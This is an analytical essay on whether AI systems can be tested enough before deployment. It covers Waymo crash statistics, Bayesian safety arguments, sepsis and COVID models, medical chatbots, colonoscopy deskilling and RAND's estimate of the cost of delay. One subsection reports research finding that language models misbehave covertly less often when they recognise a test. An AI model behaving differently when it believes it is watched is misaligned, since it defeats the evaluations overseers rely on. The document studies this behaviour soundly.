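A rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles implies about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with none over that distance would just about pass the zero-death test, but Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability, a website that follows such incidents, describes one in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved an empty Waymo car. Boing Boing (2025) reported another in Tempe, near Phoenix, that September. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a federal report of what is probably the same crash, in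 which a Waymo car and a motorcycle collided and another car left the scene.

Waymo does not publish a count of fatal crashes. It has had roughly three crashes with a serious injury or a death, and its rates suggest that two were around San Francisco and one around Phoenix. If these include both known fatal crashes, the number of fatal crashes by June 2026 was two or three. It could be higher, because Waymo adds a crash to this category only after obtaining the police report.

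If two crashes caused one death each, the fleet's rate would be 0.74 per 100 million miles, and the 95% upper limit would be 2.3, about twice the national rate. With three deaths, the limit would be 2.9. A fleet as deadly as the average American driver would have two or fewer deaths over this distance 43% of the time, so we can't tell from the death count whether Waymo's cars kill more or fewer people than human drivers do.

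The national rate is also a poor comparison for Waymo's cars. It counts each death against the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas a death in a collision between a Waymo car and a human-driven one counts in full against Waymo's miles. Waymo illustrates this mismatch with American crashes of all kinds in 2022, when there were 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Correcting for this would raise the human figure. But the national rate also includes freeways and fast rural roads, while Waymo's count covers city streets, where lower speeds make crashes less deadly.

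A death in the count does not mean that the software failed. Boing Boing reports that the television station Arizona's Family reviewed 71 Waymo crashes documented by police in the Phoenix area. Officers found the Waymo car not at fault in 87% of them.

More miles are coming quickly. Waymo had passed 220 million by March, according to Quartz (2026), so it added about 50 million in three months. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take 55 years. But if the cars halve the death rate, less than 2 billion miles would probably show it, which is under ten years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing. (These figures assume one look at the data at the end. Checking the results as they arrive requires sequential tests, which allow for the repeated looks.)

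### Less severe crashes and reconstructed ones

Companies and researchers try to avoid this wait by studying events that happen more often. Waymo (2026) reports that over only 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 94% fewer crashes that set off an airbag. Both differences were too large to be explained by chance. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance. Waymo's cars had none, but a fleet no better than human drivers would have had about a 30% chance of having none too.

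Researchers can draw conclusions about deaths from such figures only if they assume that the new system's crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes. That is plausible for ordinary collisions, where injuries depend on the same physics whoever is driving. It is less plausible for a defect that makes a car fail to detect a certain kind of obstacle at full speed, because such a defect might kill someone without first causing a series of minor crashes.

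Waymo's statistics count serious injuries and deaths together, partly because a technology that caused deaths but few serious injuries would look safer than it was if deaths were left out. But the combined category can still hide such a technology. A fleet that prevented every serious injury but killed people at the national rate would also have about three crashes in this category, the same 95% reduction that Waymo reports. Nobody has suggested how a car could behave like that, and the large drop in airbag crashes is evidence against it. Less severe crashes are good evidence about deaths, but they can't rule out a rare and unusual defect.

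Developers can also test the software in simulations of crashes that have already killed people. Waymo obtained information on every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and reconstructed the 72 that happened within its service area, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo autonomous vehicle simulation car crash deaths*. In two-vehicle crashes, it replaced each driver in turn with its software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

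The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because a car that obeys the speed limit and never drinks would not start many of these crashes. The 82% is better evidence of the software's skill, though it depends on a simulator's predictions of what everyone else would have done. Neither result measures the deaths that the software would cause, because the crashes studied all came from human drivers and include none that only software would have. Ordinary simulation can include invented situations, but only those that engineers or their programs create.

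### Giving credit for what engineers already know

Before a car goes on the road, engineers learn a good deal about it by checking its software, testing its brakes and running it in simulation. The 3/n limit ignores this knowledge, but Bayesian inference can include it. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and adjusts these probabilities as results come in.

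Few assessors could honestly state a probability for every possible death rate, and when there are few or no deaths, the conclusion can depend more on these guessed probabilities than on the driving data. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this problem, originally for conventional safety-critical software. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that a system meets a target. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

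Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to the 275 million miles. Suppose that a company is 90% confident that its cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the most pessimistic case, the other 10% is the chance that the cars are very slightly more dangerous than human drivers, because much more dangerous cars would soon give themselves away. The odds that the cars meet the target are then 9 to 1. Cars that just met it would have a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and cars slightly worse than human drivers would have a 47% chance. After 69 million miles without a death, the odds are therefore

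9 × 0.99/0.47 ≈ 19 to 1,

or 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The company needs only a quarter of the 275 million miles. If it had begun with 10% confidence instead of 90%, it would need 476 million.

A single death greatly changes the result. The company's confidence might have rested on the cars being almost perfect, which a death nearly rules out. After one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, while the standard method requires about 240 million. Waymo could use the 69 million figure only if it counted just the deaths that its software caused and there had been none.

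The initial confidence also has to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can check simple software far more thoroughly than machine learning. But even a little doubt can greatly increase the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an engineering argument that puts the chance of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it due to that doubt. Engineers have been wrongly confident before, as with the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

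### Claiming less at the start

A company that wants to run ten cars for a month doesn't have to prove that a million cars would be safe for decades. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a precedent in aviation. The Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights by then, while flight tests before certification might include only about 1,000. Tests on that scale can't show that an aircraft type will be safe for its whole life, but they can support confidence in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. Six months of safe flights then support confidence in the next six.

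Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how far this reasoning can go. In the simplest version, the assessor states only how confident they are that the system has no dangerous design fault. The table shows how high this confidence must be to support a claim, after a period without mishaps, that the next period will also have none.

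| Length of the next period | For 90% confidence in no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the operation so far | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal to the operation so far | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times the operation so far | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times the operation so far | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who gives the system at most a 50% chance of being free of faults can still be 95% confident that it will run without failure for a short further period. For a very long period, the past operation adds almost nothing, and the assessor has to rely on their initial confidence that the system is free of faults.

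The calculation assumes the worst kind of fault for the next period, one rare enough to have gone unnoticed so far but common enough to appear soon. A more common fault would probably have appeared already, and a much rarer one would probably not appear for a while longer. If the next period is short, even the worst kind of fault is unlikely to appear in it.

Bishop and colleagues give an example with test cars that each drive 10,000 kilometers a month. The company is 80% confident that the cars' accident rate is very low, and wants to be 90% confident that the next stage will have no accidents. After one car has driven for a month, the company can run three cars for the next month, and then nine for a third. By then the cars have driven a total of 13 car-months, so the company can run another 39, or a little over four months for a fleet of nine.

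A growing fleet uses up its allowance sooner. With 92% initial confidence, past operation supports five times as much further operation at 95% confidence. A fleet of constant size could therefore run for five more years after a clean first year. If the company keeps adding cars at a steady rate, the same allowance lasts about 17 months.

This approach can justify a small start on much weaker evidence than a full release would need, and it gives a regulator a definite limit to enforce. But 80% confidence still leaves up to a one-in-five chance that a mishap will eventually happen, and the method provides no way to judge whether that is acceptable to the people on the road. In the simplest version, a single mishap caused by the design removes all confidence, because it proves that the system has a fault. That is reasonable in the first weeks, but a large fleet will eventually have a mishap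 even if it is acceptably safe. Bishop and colleagues had no solution for the period in between.

### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that future driving will be like past driving. A summer's driving can't support a claim about winter, and one test car can't sample every district where a fleet will later run. The calculations also assume that the car stays the same, but companies often update its software. Bishop and colleagues think the assumption suits a self-driving truck in a mine much better than a car for public roads.

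Waymo's statistics combine the miles driven by all its software versions, because separating them would leave too little data on each. Suppose one version drove the 50 million miles of one recent quarter without a death. The 3/n rule would then exclude only rates above 6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the national rate.

Waymo answers that it checks every release separately before putting it on the road, and that the crash record confirms these checks work. It is sensible to treat miles driven on earlier releases as evidence about the company's process. But the same arithmetic applies to releases. If 30 in a row had turned out well, that would rule out only a chance above about 1 in 10 that the next one is dangerous.

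Extrapolating a trend of improvement has a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's test data, which included 528 occasions when control passed to the human driver. They put their best estimate for the next handover at about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such forecasts can help a company plan its testing, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using them to show that a car is safe. If the latest update made the car much worse, the forecasts would not reflect this until the car failed.

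Evidence from before a change can still count if the company can show that the change did not make the car less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes several recent extensions of conservative Bayesian inference to changing vehicles. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a car moves from an area where 14% of situations are hazardous to one where 9% are. The assessor is 80% confident that the car meets a strict target, and 90% confident that the move does not make failures more likely. After 200 failure-free situations in the new area, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 situation in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free situations from the old area raises this only to 89.9%, and further evidence from the old area adds little,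 because it can't show whether the two areas are comparable.

### Rare failures of language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, handle so many requests that even a very rare failure can happen many times. If a developer sees no dangerous answer in 1,000 test conversations, there could still be up to 3,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations, according to the 3/n rule.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from each test. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question safely on one try and dangerously on another. The researchers estimated the probability of a dangerous answer to each question, either by asking it many times or by using the probability that the model assigned to a specific harmful text. These estimates can distinguish a question with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous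 answer from one with a 1-in-a-billion chance, even if both got safe answers in the test.

They found that the highest probability in a set of questions rises in a regular way as the set grows. When they converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), the highest scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to predict the probability for the most dangerous question in a much larger set.

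To check the method, they generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of at most 1,000 questions to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts were far off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that it should have fixed.

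The method extends the reach of a test up to about 1,000 times, but the most popular models handle billions of requests a day. It also assumes that test questions resemble those people will ask after release, and that people trying to misuse the model don't adapt to its answers. Developers have to choose in advance which behavior to measure, so the method can't detect a harm that nobody has thought to look for.

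## Harms that appear only in use

A bigger test helps only if its cases resemble real use. If a program fails on a kind of patient that its developer left out of the tests, a million test cases can miss the failure as easily as a thousand. Premise 3 looks strongest for harms like this, because they seem to appear only in real use.

However, developers can look for such harms before release in two ways. In laboratory learning, they use tests and study that need no deployment. In parallel running, they run an AI system beside existing practice without letting its output affect anyone, as when a hospital records a program's advice but hides it from the doctors. Premise 3 holds only for harms that both methods would miss or take too long to find.

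### Patients unlike those in the test

One in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment can save patients, but sepsis is hard to recognize as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

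Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had an "area under the curve" of 76% to 83%. This is the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so guessing would achieve 50%. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, ignoring any score that came after a doctor had stepped in. The figure fell to 63%, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the alert level the researchers studied, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with the condition.

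Much of the fault in this case lay in Epic's own test, although people often cite the case as an example of a model failing on new patients. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that the model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors recognized, at the time they recognized it. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could simply reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. Such a test would have overstated the model's performance even on the patients it was built from.

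The same model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside checks ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%.

In 2022 Epic released a replacement for the model that dealt with several of these criticisms and can be tuned to each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its area under the curve at those systems ranged from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the original, and it did better on every measure at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, though more than 100 organizations still used the original.

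Even the better model performs differently from one hospital to another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer than 60%. The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients already met the criteria for sepsis by then and had no blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. A developer with excellent patient data could still overlook how quickly each hospital's laboratory works.

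Laboratory learning could have revealed nearly all of this. The Michigan team needed only old records and a sensible definition of sepsis, and its study put no patient at risk. Parallel running would also have tested performance under live conditions, such as late blood counts.

No records or tests from before the pandemic could have included COVID-19 patients. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first such patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that the new patients may have made the model less accurate, but that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of staff. Some of the alerts may have been accurate, since more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. A hospital running the model silently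 would have seen the increase in alerts without staff having to answer them, but only if the silent run had continued into the pandemic.

### Tools built in a hurry

The pandemic also prompted researchers to build new tools quickly. Hospitals were overwhelmed, and some countries were short of the standard laboratory test for the virus. A program that recognized COVID-19 on a chest scan could have helped, so premise 1 was easy to satisfy.

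Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for every such program described between January and early October 2020. They found 2,212 papers, of which 319 were relevant on a full reading. Most of those explained their methods too poorly to be assessed. None of the remaining 61 papers (62 in the review's final version) described a model fit for clinical use.

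Many of the faults were basic. Only 13 of the 61 papers tested a model on data from a different source, and one of those 13 unknowingly used data that the model was trained on. Some papers took their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from children, so a model could have scored well by telling adults from children. Anyone could add images to the public collections, and researchers couldn't confirm that the patients labeled as having COVID-19 had it.

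Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reached a similar verdict in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which covered a wider range of models, including ones that used no images. According to *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*, they judged all 50 models for predicting how ill patients would become "poorly reported, highly biased, and overly optimistic". One of the 50 had an area under the curve of 90%, based on 27 patients.

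These reviews cover the first months of an emergency, so they don't show how well AI reads scans today. Researchers also now have reporting guidelines for AI prediction models, which Wong and colleagues followed. The episode still bears on premise 3, because the argument for haste was as strong as it is ever likely to be. People were dying, and every month of testing seemed to mean more deaths. But delaying a tool leads to more deaths only if the tool works, and an ordinary laboratory check on scans from another hospital would have exposed the flaws in many of these models without putting anyone at risk.

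### Users unlike the people who test the system

A program can answer well when a doctor describes a case precisely but poorly when a frightened person leaves out the main symptom. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

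The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each one or two scenarios, asking what they would do and which conditions they had in mind. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and worse at naming conditions.

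Information got lost at several points in the conversations. A relevant condition came up in only about 69% of them, compared with 95% when the models had the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out important details. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a relevant condition came up, people often left it out of their answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

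Two common kinds of test would have missed the problem. The researchers gave the models 236 exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. They also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did well on different scenarios than people did.

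The results are dated, because the models were current in the autumn of 2024 and newer ones are much more capable. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details, as a doctor would. Bean and colleagues consider their results a lower bound, though they doubt that better exam scores will automatically help real users. The participants also weren't ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or panic and describe them worse.

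A laboratory study with ordinary people revealed this harm before any patient had to rely on the advice. More exam questions would not have revealed it, and neither would parallel running, because nobody can misunderstand advice they never see. Collecting the data took less than eight weeks, and the participants cost about £2,900, at £2.25 each. A company that releases a medical chatbot without such a study can't blame the limits of testing for harms the study would have found. Real use is still needed to learn how people behave when they are in pain, or when they have relied on a chatbot for months, which is a particular concern in mental health.

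### Models that behave differently in tests

A language model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tested models for covert misbehavior, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found evidence that models misbehaved covertly less often because they recognized a test, and more often when they did not. Tests may therefore overstate how well a model will behave in use.

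Adding more tests of the same sort would repeat the error. Developers can try in the laboratory to make tests harder to recognize, but they can't be sure they have succeeded. Parallel running is more promising, because the model receives copies of real requests while nobody acts on its answers. This works well for single answers, but less well for long conversations, where each message depends on the previous answer, or for tasks in which the model has to act and see the result. Some of the evidence about those conversations and tasks has to come from use.

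### Skills that fade

Other harms develop in the people who work with an AI system and may take months to appear. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that detection rates across 44 trials averaged 44.7% with such a system and 36.7% without.

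*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how the same doctors perform when the AI is off. Four Polish centers had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

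But the study was observational, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Workload increased, for example. After Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, the centers filled the free places from their waiting lists, and examinations of all kinds rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that busier, more tired doctors might find less. Osmani also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

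Zhou also objects that the patients differed between the two periods in ways that statistical adjustment may not have fully accounted for. Zhou adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking, and that the detection rate was low from the start.

The study gives two further reasons for doubt. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the other 14 fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that chance could explain. If the five had kept their earlier rate, the overall drop would have been about two points instead of six. Budzyń and colleagues also note that centers with unusually high rates tend to fall back toward the average anyway.

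The other doubt concerns the examinations done with AI in the later period. Their detection rate was 25.3%, above the 22.4% without AI but below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. The doctors may have got worse, with AI making up only part of the loss. In that case, patients would have been better off if AI had never been introduced, and earlier trials may have overstated its benefit by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the workload may have reduced detection both with and without AI. The study can't settle which explanation is right. It found no fall in the detection of advanced adenomas or cancers, but there were too few of these for that to be reassuring.

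Later evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only this one study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy* reports that a prospective trial found neither a gain nor a loss of skill. That trial is probably the Norwegian one described in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which measured how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters wide. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that AI weakens doctors' unaided performance.

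Laboratory work can provide a warning. In one experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes moved less around the screen when AI was marking growths. But a laboratory session can't show how a habit will develop over three months, and parallel running can't show it at all, because doctors don't come to rely on advice they never see. Only real use can reveal this harm, though it doesn't have to be widespread. The researchers want trials in which doctors work for a period with AI and a period without, in random order, and a few hospitals could run such a trial.

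### When everyone uses the same system

Other effects depend on how many people use a system. The most obvious is that the system repeats the same mistake everywhere it is used. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London told the Science Media Centre that a biased AI left unsupervised could make its own mistakes "at a massive scale". Doctors make mistakes too, but different doctors make different ones, which protects patients who see more than one.

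The earlier stroke example, in which doctors miss 17.5% of strokes and the invented program 12%, shows how much this can matter. Suppose now that each patient gets a second opinion. If two doctors make their mistakes independently, the chance that both miss a stroke is

0.175 × 0.175 ≈ 3%.

If both doctors follow the program, they both miss the same 12% of strokes. Although each doctor's opinion would be more accurate, the pair would miss four times as many strokes as they would without the program. The real increase would be smaller because some strokes are hard for anyone to spot, so doctors' mistakes are not fully independent. A test that compares the program with one doctor at a time would not show this problem, but researchers could find it in the laboratory by checking whether the program misses strokes that a second doctor would catch.

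Widespread use also changes what other people do, which can distort the evidence about the system. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a test for infection and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing. But an alert may prompt a doctor to order the test and the antibiotics, which makes the alert look correct. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the hospitals introduced the new model, so the effect was probably small. However, the new model replaced an existing alert system, and the effect could be larger in hospitals introducing alerts for the first time. Wong and colleagues say there is no standard solution.

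Testing both models silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts too much to turn them off. A hospital therefore has to do any parallel testing before it starts relying on a system.

Medical chatbots could affect people who don't use them, because so many others do. Companies have a reason to make chatbots cautious, and cautious chatbots may send more people to emergency rooms. Bean and colleagues saw no clear sign of this but recommend watching for it. A shift too small to detect in 600 responses could still matter when millions of people ask for advice.

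Widespread use of AI can also leave nobody able to work without it. If a few doctors in a few hospitals lose a skill, others can still teach it, but if a whole generation never learns it, a hospital whose system fails has nobody to turn to. Eric Poon of Duke Health observed that "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" (quoted in Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, was less worried. He had once feared that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications, and surgeons rarely need the old skill. This is a fair reply where the new method can eventually handle the emergencies that once required the old one, but that took years, and in the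 meantime patients depended on surgeons who still had the old skill.

Some effects of scale are predictable. Before the San Francisco blackout, engineers could have estimated the backlog by multiplying the number of cars by the number of requests each might send, or by simulating it. Changes in behavior are much harder to calculate, such as how doctors will order tests, whom hospitals will stop training, and how millions of patients will respond to advice. Parallel running reveals little about these changes because it is designed to leave everyone's behavior unchanged. Only real use can provide evidence of such harms, and small-scale use may not be enough.

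### Where premise 3 holds

To support early use, a developer has to say what kind of harm might remain after testing and why neither the laboratory nor parallel running could find it in a reasonable time. It isn't enough to say that testing won't reveal everything. That is true of every product, so if it were enough, premise 3 would hold even for a product that nobody had tested.

By that standard, premise 3 holds for habits people form over months of real work, for how institutions and the public adapt to a widely used system, and for future conditions, such as a new disease. It also holds in part for language models that recognize tests, as long as developers can't make the tests convincing. It does not hold for a hospital's existing patients, whose records are already available to check, or for the mistakes ordinary people make with a chatbot, which a company can study in weeks. In those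 cases, claiming that some harms appear only in use is an excuse for poor testing, even if existing practice is harming many people in the meantime.

Even where premise 3 holds, using an AI may not be enough to reveal its harms. Researchers found the drop in detection at the Polish centers because the AI was off on some days and because they had counted what the doctors found before the centers introduced it. If the centers had left it on every day, nobody could have known how well the doctors did without it.

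## The cost of waiting and how much evidence to require

Premise 3 can hold simply because too many people would die during further testing. Advocates of early release often argue this way. When NHTSA proposed a policy on automated vehicles, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, warned that it might increase road deaths by delaying the technology. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues similarly that when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, lets a bad drug through, newspapers write about the victims, but the people who die because it holds back a good one go unnoticed in "an invisible graveyard".

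Those deaths are as real as the others. How many there are depends on assumptions that a slogan like "delay kills" leaves out.

### RAND's estimate for driverless cars

The best-known estimate comes from RAND. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates road deaths year by year, with and without driverless cars. The user supplies the assumptions, including how much people will drive, how fast ordinary cars get safer, how quickly driverless cars spread, and how safe driverless cars are at first and later.

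Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 combinations of assumptions, and in each they compared releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, releasing at 10% saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions, and in the long term under all of them. The full RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, adds that waiting saved almost as many lives as early release in some cases and led to more than half a million additional deaths in others.

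RAND published one pair of scenarios in detail.

| | Release in 2020 | Release in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | nearly perfect |
| Cars about 90% safer than human drivers | by 2035 | from 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A simplified calculation helps show where the difference comes from. Suppose that adoption and safety both rise in a straight line, and that 52,000 people a year would die without driverless cars (more than now, because RAND assumed that travel would grow). The early start then saves 1.09 million lives and the later start saves 560,000, close to RAND's totals. Only about 160,000 of the 530,000 additional lives are saved before 2040. The other 370,000 are saved afterwards, when the cars are equally safe in both scenarios but far more people use them in the early-start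 scenario.

Most of the benefit in this example therefore comes from starting adoption 20 years earlier. Learning from miles driven contributes less, since the cars that stay off the market become nearly perfect only five years later than the others. This learning would matter more if cars could hardly improve without wide use. Kalra and Groves thought this likely, because the software learns from situations on the road.

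The same calculation gives two estimates of the deaths caused by a one-year delay. If adoption and improvement both run a year late from then on, the delay causes about 37,000 additional deaths by 2070. If they catch up by the following year, it causes only about 70, the number of deaths the cars would have prevented in their first year. Anyone who claims that a year's delay kills tens of thousands of people is assuming that the industry never makes up the lost time.

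### What the model takes for granted

In all 500 scenarios, the cars are already at least 10% safer than human drivers when they go on sale. Releasing such cars early can increase deaths only in unusual ways, for instance by leading people to travel over 11% more in them, so it is not very surprising that the scenarios agree. Each scenario is also a set of assumptions rather than a piece of evidence, and Kalra and Groves state that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve.

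A regulator assessing a new self-driving car doesn't know whether it is 10% safer than a human driver or 10% more dangerous. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. RAND's model estimates the harm from waiting on the assumption that premise 2 is true, so it can't help a regulator who doubts that premise.

In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, testimony to Congress, Kalra (2017) mentions the bolder argument that cars somewhat worse than human drivers might still deserve release if use would quickly make them better. In the simplified calculation, if the cars started out 10% more dangerous than human drivers but still became 90% safer by 2035, they would cause about 40 extra deaths in the first 18 months, and the total number of lives saved by 2070 would fall by less than 1%. But the argument depends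 entirely on the improvement. If the cars spread on schedule and stayed 10% more dangerous, they would be causing about 600 extra deaths a year by the sixth year.

Kalra's testimony also describes how regulators overestimated the benefits of airbags. In 1977 NHTSA expected them to save about 9,000 lives a year. They came to save 2,000 to 3,000, partly because far more people began wearing seat belts, leaving fewer deaths for airbags to prevent. Early airbags also inflated hard enough to protect an unbelted adult man, and that force could kill children and small women. NHTSA attributed 291 deaths between 1990 and July 2008 to airbags.

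Airbags still saved far more people than they killed. Kalra points out that the technology was reasonably mature by the early 1970s, when very few cars had it, but that regulators did not require it in all new cars until 1999. Thousands of people might have lived if it had spread sooner. The history supports both sides, because delay did harm but the official estimate of that harm was three or four times too high.

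Kalra, one of the RAND researchers, thought the best policy probably lay between releasing driverless cars as soon as they beat the average driver and waiting until they were nearly perfect. Kalra reasoned that a bad crash could turn the public against the cars and halt the industry, possibly causing the greatest loss of life of all. Something like this happened to Cruise. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, recounts that the robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the curb with the pedestrian pinned underneath. California fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. Waymo kept growing, though, so the backlash did not stop the whole industry.

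Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, an autonomous vehicle start-up, and was its president at the time of the research. The spouse had previously been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND disclosed this and says that neither the spouse nor the companies influenced the report, which was peer-reviewed. Readers can test the result themselves by changing its assumptions, which are public.

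### How adoption has actually gone

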